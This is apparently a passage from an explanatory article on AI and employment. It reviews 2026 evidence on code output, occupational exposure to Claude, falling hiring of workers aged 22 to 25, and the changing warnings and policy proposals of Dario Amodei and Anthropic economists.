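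The agents also spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond, and the researchers concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck. Hochstein noted that, by the study's estimate, an employee in engineering or research would need 424 hours a week to read everything their agents write, when a week has only 168. An engineer who spent ten hours a week reading would get through about 2% of it.

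This changes how useful retrying is. The user can start three more attempts with almost no effort, but someone still has to check whether any of them is right. When a whole company works this way, more of the job becomes supervision. The share of Claude sessions that employees spent on "meta-work", such as planning for agents and monitoring them, rose from 10% to 22%.

### Much more code, slightly more software

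Amodei told Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, but moments later limited the claim to some teams, according to the website The State of AI. Mann's 95% figure probably also applies only to some teams.

Code is only valuable if it becomes software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The table gives their estimates for autocomplete, interactive agents like Claude Code, and agents that work unsupervised.

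| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times (up 180%) |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times (up 50%) |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times (up 30%) |

Mann's "10x more code or 20x more code" describes the first row well. But releases rose by only 30%, because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when it is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimated that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes at these later stages, so extra code helps little unless people also have more time to work on it.

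This is partly reassuring for programmers' jobs. If AI raises finished output per developer by 30%, demand for software has to grow by only 30%, not tenfold, to keep them all employed. But demand may not be growing even that much. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps but no increase in total app use. Mann's larger pie depends on customers wanting a lot more software, and the marketplace data show no sign of that. However, the study leaves out software that companies buy or build for their own use, which could account for much of the unmet demand Mann was counting on.

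## What 2026 showed about jobs, and how Amodei's warnings changed

Amodei widened his warning in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling AI a "general labor substitute for humans". He expected it to replace less skilled workers first and then more skilled ones, and he feared a lasting underclass with no work or very low pay, as Lichtenberg recounted in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic's own economists looked for job losses in US data and found hardly any sign of them.

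### The gap between what AI can do and what people use it for

Economists sort jobs by their exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do or already does. These two measures differ widely for computer and mathematical occupations. According to an older set of ratings that Anthropic's economists used, language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in those occupations. When the economists looked at how people were using Claude at work, it covered only 33% of the tasks.

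They called their own measure "observed exposure". A task counts in full if people have automated it with Claude, and half if Claude only helps someone do it. The economists weighted each task by the time it takes. Suppose a bookkeeper spends 40% of her time on data entry that Claude does alone, 20% on emails she writes with Claude's help, and the rest on phone calls. Her observed exposure is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 50%.

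Some of the gap comes from legal restrictions, missing software and the need for a person to check the work. Claude could in theory help a pharmacy authorize drug refills, for example, but the economists never saw anyone use it for that.

Programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, followed by customer-service representatives. Those are the two fields Mann had named eight months earlier. Data-entry workers, who have very little headroom, were also near the top, at 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had no measurable exposure.

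The results fit Mann's remark about lower-skill jobs less well. The most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more on average than workers with no exposure and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. These workers are closer to the white-collar group in Amodei's warning. But the measure depends on who uses Claude, so it probably overstates the exposure of programmers compared with people whose employers use other AI products.

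To look for job losses, the economists compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those with no exposure. The gap had barely changed since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the change was too small to distinguish from zero. The method could detect a difference of roughly one percentage point. A recession for office workers like that of 2007–2009 would have doubled their unemployment rate from 3% to 6%, which the economists would have detected.

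The comparison would miss any rise in unemployment that AI caused equally in every occupation, for instance because laid-off office workers stopped eating at restaurants. The survey also records unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked isn't counted as an unemployed programmer.

For that reason, the economists also measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. In exposed occupations, that rate had fallen by 14% compared with 2022, while people over 25 saw no such drop. The result was only just statistically significant, and some of the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school.

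### Fewer jobs for people aged 22 to 25

The payroll study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* is better suited to finding an effect on young workers, because it covers millions of people each month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated it in August 2026 with records up to June from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed of five groups of occupations had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while in the other three it had grown by about 10%. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (1 − 89/110).

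The same calculation gave 15% a year earlier. The 16% in the 2025 version came from a different method, which adjusted for changes at each firm, so it isn't the right starting point for measuring the increase.

Workers over 30 in the exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall. Employers hired fewer young people, much as Axios had predicted in its account of how companies would adopt AI, but did not dismiss them more often than before. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly *Canaries dashboard* gives results for particular occupations, including the two Mann discussed.

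| Occupation | Exposure | Employment at ages 22–25 since November 2022 | Employment at older ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Highest group | Large decline | Modest declines in the next-youngest groups, growth in the rest |
| Customer-service representatives | Highest group | Noticeable decline | Decline at 26–30, growth in the rest |
| Stock clerks | Second-lowest group | Little relationship with age | Little relationship with age |
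| Home health aides | Two lowest groups | Larger gains than at other ages | Smaller gains |

Mann said people in software and customer service were getting more done, and experienced workers in both fields have also seen job growth. For beginners, Amodei's warning was more accurate. The pattern is more surprising in customer service, because if headroom were the same for everyone in an occupation, 45-year-old call-center workers should be in as much trouble as 23-year-olds, but so far they are in less.

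Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at replacing codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and worse at replacing knowledge gained through practice. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little practical experience. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mostly work alongside it.

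How much of the shortfall AI caused is still uncertain. One rival explanation is that higher interest rates after 2022 hit employers of young office workers especially hard. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, argued that this doesn't explain the drop in entry-level hiring well, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Without any adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When the researchers adjusted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the difference shrank to about 9 points. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it shrank to 8, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have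 reduced demand for graduates. But AI is also best at the work graduates do, so adjusting for education may remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The shortfall is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records.

A 19% shortfall is compatible with a steady unemployment rate because the group is small. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the ADP sample in November 2022, and 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups, or about 4.2% of all jobs. If employment there had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, the sample would have had roughly 0.9% more jobs. Even if everyone who missed out was looking for work and found nothing else, the unemployment rate would be less than one percentage point higher, and many of them will have taken other jobs.

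Weakness in the job market is easier to see among recent graduates, whose unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. The institute thought AI might be partly responsible.

### Amodei in May: the last 10% of the job

By May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. Speaking alongside Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase at an Anthropic event for the financial industry, he argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", and each person gets about ten times as much done. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, described this as a change of narrative.

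Amodei drew on two older ideas, the Jevons paradox and Amdahl's law. The first comes from a 19th-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper power. The second, from computer science, is that the slowest part of a system limits its speed, and here that part is the 10% that people still do.

As in Mann's customer-service example, the remaining 10% of the work keeps everyone fully occupied only if customers want ten times as much as before. At 99% automation, demand would have to be 100 times its original level. An argument that works well for a job that is 90% automated may therefore fail for the same job a year or two later.

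Amodei raised a version of this problem himself, saying that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and that straining the economy this way could cause "this big disruption". Markets need time to find uses for cheaper work, and people need time to retrain. He also said companies could choose to do the same work with fewer people or do more with the same number, and that the second option "requires creativity".

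### Amodei in June: job loss as "an intrinsic property"

A month later, Amodei's emphasis had changed again. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that there was "a decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI reproduces human thinking so broadly. He added in a footnote that the pace of AI might overwhelm the Jevons paradox, which he had relied on in May.

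The two positions are compatible if the first describes the next few years and the second describes what follows, but Amodei did not say when the shift from one to the other would happen. His May argument is closest to what Mann said about the near term. Mann's remark that job replacement is eventually "coming for all of us" is closer to the June essay.

In the essay, Amodei wrote little about how many jobs would be lost and much more about what governments should do. He thought economic growth might become easy to achieve but hard to share, leaving the economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". He asked for better statistics on AI and jobs, and for incentives to slow job losses. If demand for labor fell permanently, he wanted long-term income support, such as a universal basic income funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. He considered people's need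 for purpose more important than the money, but thought society would have to find ways to meet it without much help from policy.

Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework alongside the essay. It sets out what the US government could do at three levels of unemployment, without estimating how likely each one is.

| Unemployment rate | What Anthropic describes | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
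| About 5% | Normal headline figures, with people's skills losing value quickly | Investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retrain staff |
| About 10% | Job searches that last years, careers that end early | Longer unemployment benefits, payments for basic needs, help for the worst-hit industries |
| Above historical peaks | Record output alongside lasting mass unemployment | Income replacement for much of the workforce, perhaps through a basic income or public funds invested in AI |

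Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take a worse one. Anthropic noted that it had worked well in a US study but less well in Canada and Germany. Anthropic also found mixed evidence for traditional government retraining, and better results for short courses tied to particular employers. Mann distinguishes between workers who lack the right skills and jobs that disappear altogether, and the retraining evidence suggests that even the first problem is hard to fix.

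The 10% level is the bottom of the range Amodei gave in 2025. If unemployment got that high, Anthropic would support rules and incentives to slow the replacement of workers. It wants these measures to apply to every company because, it argues, a company that slows down alone will lose its market to the others.

Anthropic gave no number for the highest level. The 20% rate that people attribute to Mann would be above the pandemic peak but below that of the Great Depression, so it isn't clear whether it would count as the highest level. Anthropic said it was not ready to recommend specific policies for that case. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company committed $200 million to research on the economic effects of AI and $150 million to a fellowship program for people early in their careers. Unemployment at the time was 4.3%.

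### McCrory in July: no material rise in unemployment

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the March study, reviewed the evidence again in a July post on X and concluded that AI had not materially raised US unemployment. The rate was 4.2% in June, there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and the share of people of prime working age with a job was near its highest in decades. Unemployment had not risen faster in occupations where people use Claude to automate many tasks. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), a summary of the post, adds that layoffs were at pre-pandemic levels and that people were not changing occupations faster than before.

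McCrory attributed this to AI being very good at some tasks and poor at others. He found no occupation in the government's list of jobs and tasks for which Claude handles every task, and people with more expertise get better results from it. He argued that the user's expertise would matter less if Claude could manage on its own.

The first point is weaker than it sounds, because employers can cut staff even when AI does only part of each job. The point about expertise is stronger and helps explain why beginners have done worse than their older colleagues.

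The obvious reply to McCrory is that the effects on jobs lag behind the technology. Lichtenberg pointed out that cash machines did not put bank tellers out of work at first, but that teller employment fell sharply over the next two decades. Companies may also keep cutting hiring for some time before they cut staff, in which case the missing jobs for 22-year-olds are an early stage of wider job losses.

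McCrory's own figures show how long the lag could be. He estimated that the output of AI systems, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. US labor productivity grew by 2.0% a year between early 2022 and early 2026, compared with 1.6% before the pandemic. The extra 0.4 percentage points a year add up to less than 2% more output per hour over four years, and AI may not account for all of it.

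Low adoption can't be the whole reason, because studies that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimate that close to half of US workers use AI. Most of those workers seem to use it for only parts of their jobs, and a company has to reorganize the work before it needs fewer people.

Nobody can refute the lag argument unless it comes with a date. McCrory gave one when he said he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher in a year's time, "at least not because of AI". His forecast runs to July 2027 and Amodei's 2025 warning runs to May 2030, so both could turn out to be right. McCrory also accepted that AI which improves itself could change the outlook, though he did not expect that to happen soon.

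In September his team tried to work out what such a change would look like. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* models the US economy in 2030 under three scenarios. In the "substantial" scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work and growth doubles, but unemployment stays within its historical range. Unemployment rises beyond the level of a typical recession only in the "extreme" scenario, where AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself and companies adopt it quickly. Growth in that scenario reaches 15% a year, which would also meet Mann's test of more than 10%.

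| Scenario for 2030 | US output | Workers' share | Total going to workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 59.4% | $20.3 trillion |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 56.1% | $20.4 trillion |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 45.2% | $20.1 trillion |

The last column, the product of the other two, is almost the same in all three rows. In the extreme scenario the country is $10 trillion a year richer than in the modest one, but workers as a group get none of the extra money. Pay falls by more than 10% for knowledge workers and rises for everyone else. The economy could therefore grow as Mann predicts, and on schedule, without making most office workers better off.

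The model leaves out recessions and falls in spending, so it can't be used to test whether a first wave of layoffs would cause a second. Some of the economists who reviewed it thought the extreme scenario was more like a thought experiment. Others doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

### Unemployment at the end of the year, and the skeptics

By November, unemployment was down to 4.0%, lower than when Amodei published his June essay. But Rainey reported that the labor force had shrunk by a million people over the year, which makes the fall less reassuring. If all of them had instead been unemployed and looking for work, the rate would have been about 4.6%. Some will have retired or left for other reasons unrelated to AI, and even 4.6% is less than half of the lowest figure in Amodei's range.

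Many economists doubt that mass unemployment is coming. The labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards told Platformer, a technology newsletter, that much of the panic is overblown. She rejects the idea of a permanently unemployed "idle class", Sam Altman's phrase, and finds it rather classist to dismiss the resourcefulness of American workers so easily. History mostly supports her, since people have found new work after every earlier wave of automation. Amodei answers that AI, unlike a loom or a tractor, can also learn the new work. Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, took a position between the two, noting that past technologies had ended up creating enough jobs but saying "this may be different", according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*.

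Critics also suspect that AI companies profit from alarming forecasts, because investors and customers may take them as proof that the companies' products are powerful. Amodei wrote in June that he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom" and wanted governments and companies to have time to prepare. In May, Lichtenberg had raised the suspicion that Amodei sounded more optimistic because talk of a bloodbath could now hurt Anthropic, which was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon and facing new regulation. In June, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Amodei again warned of lasting job losses.

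Critics can find a selfish motive for either message, so motive is a poor guide to which one is right. McCrory's finding also helps Anthropic, which people accuse of destroying jobs. But Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues, using another company's payroll records, also found no widespread job losses and a growing shortfall for young workers, although they relied on Anthropic's data to identify which occupations people were automating.
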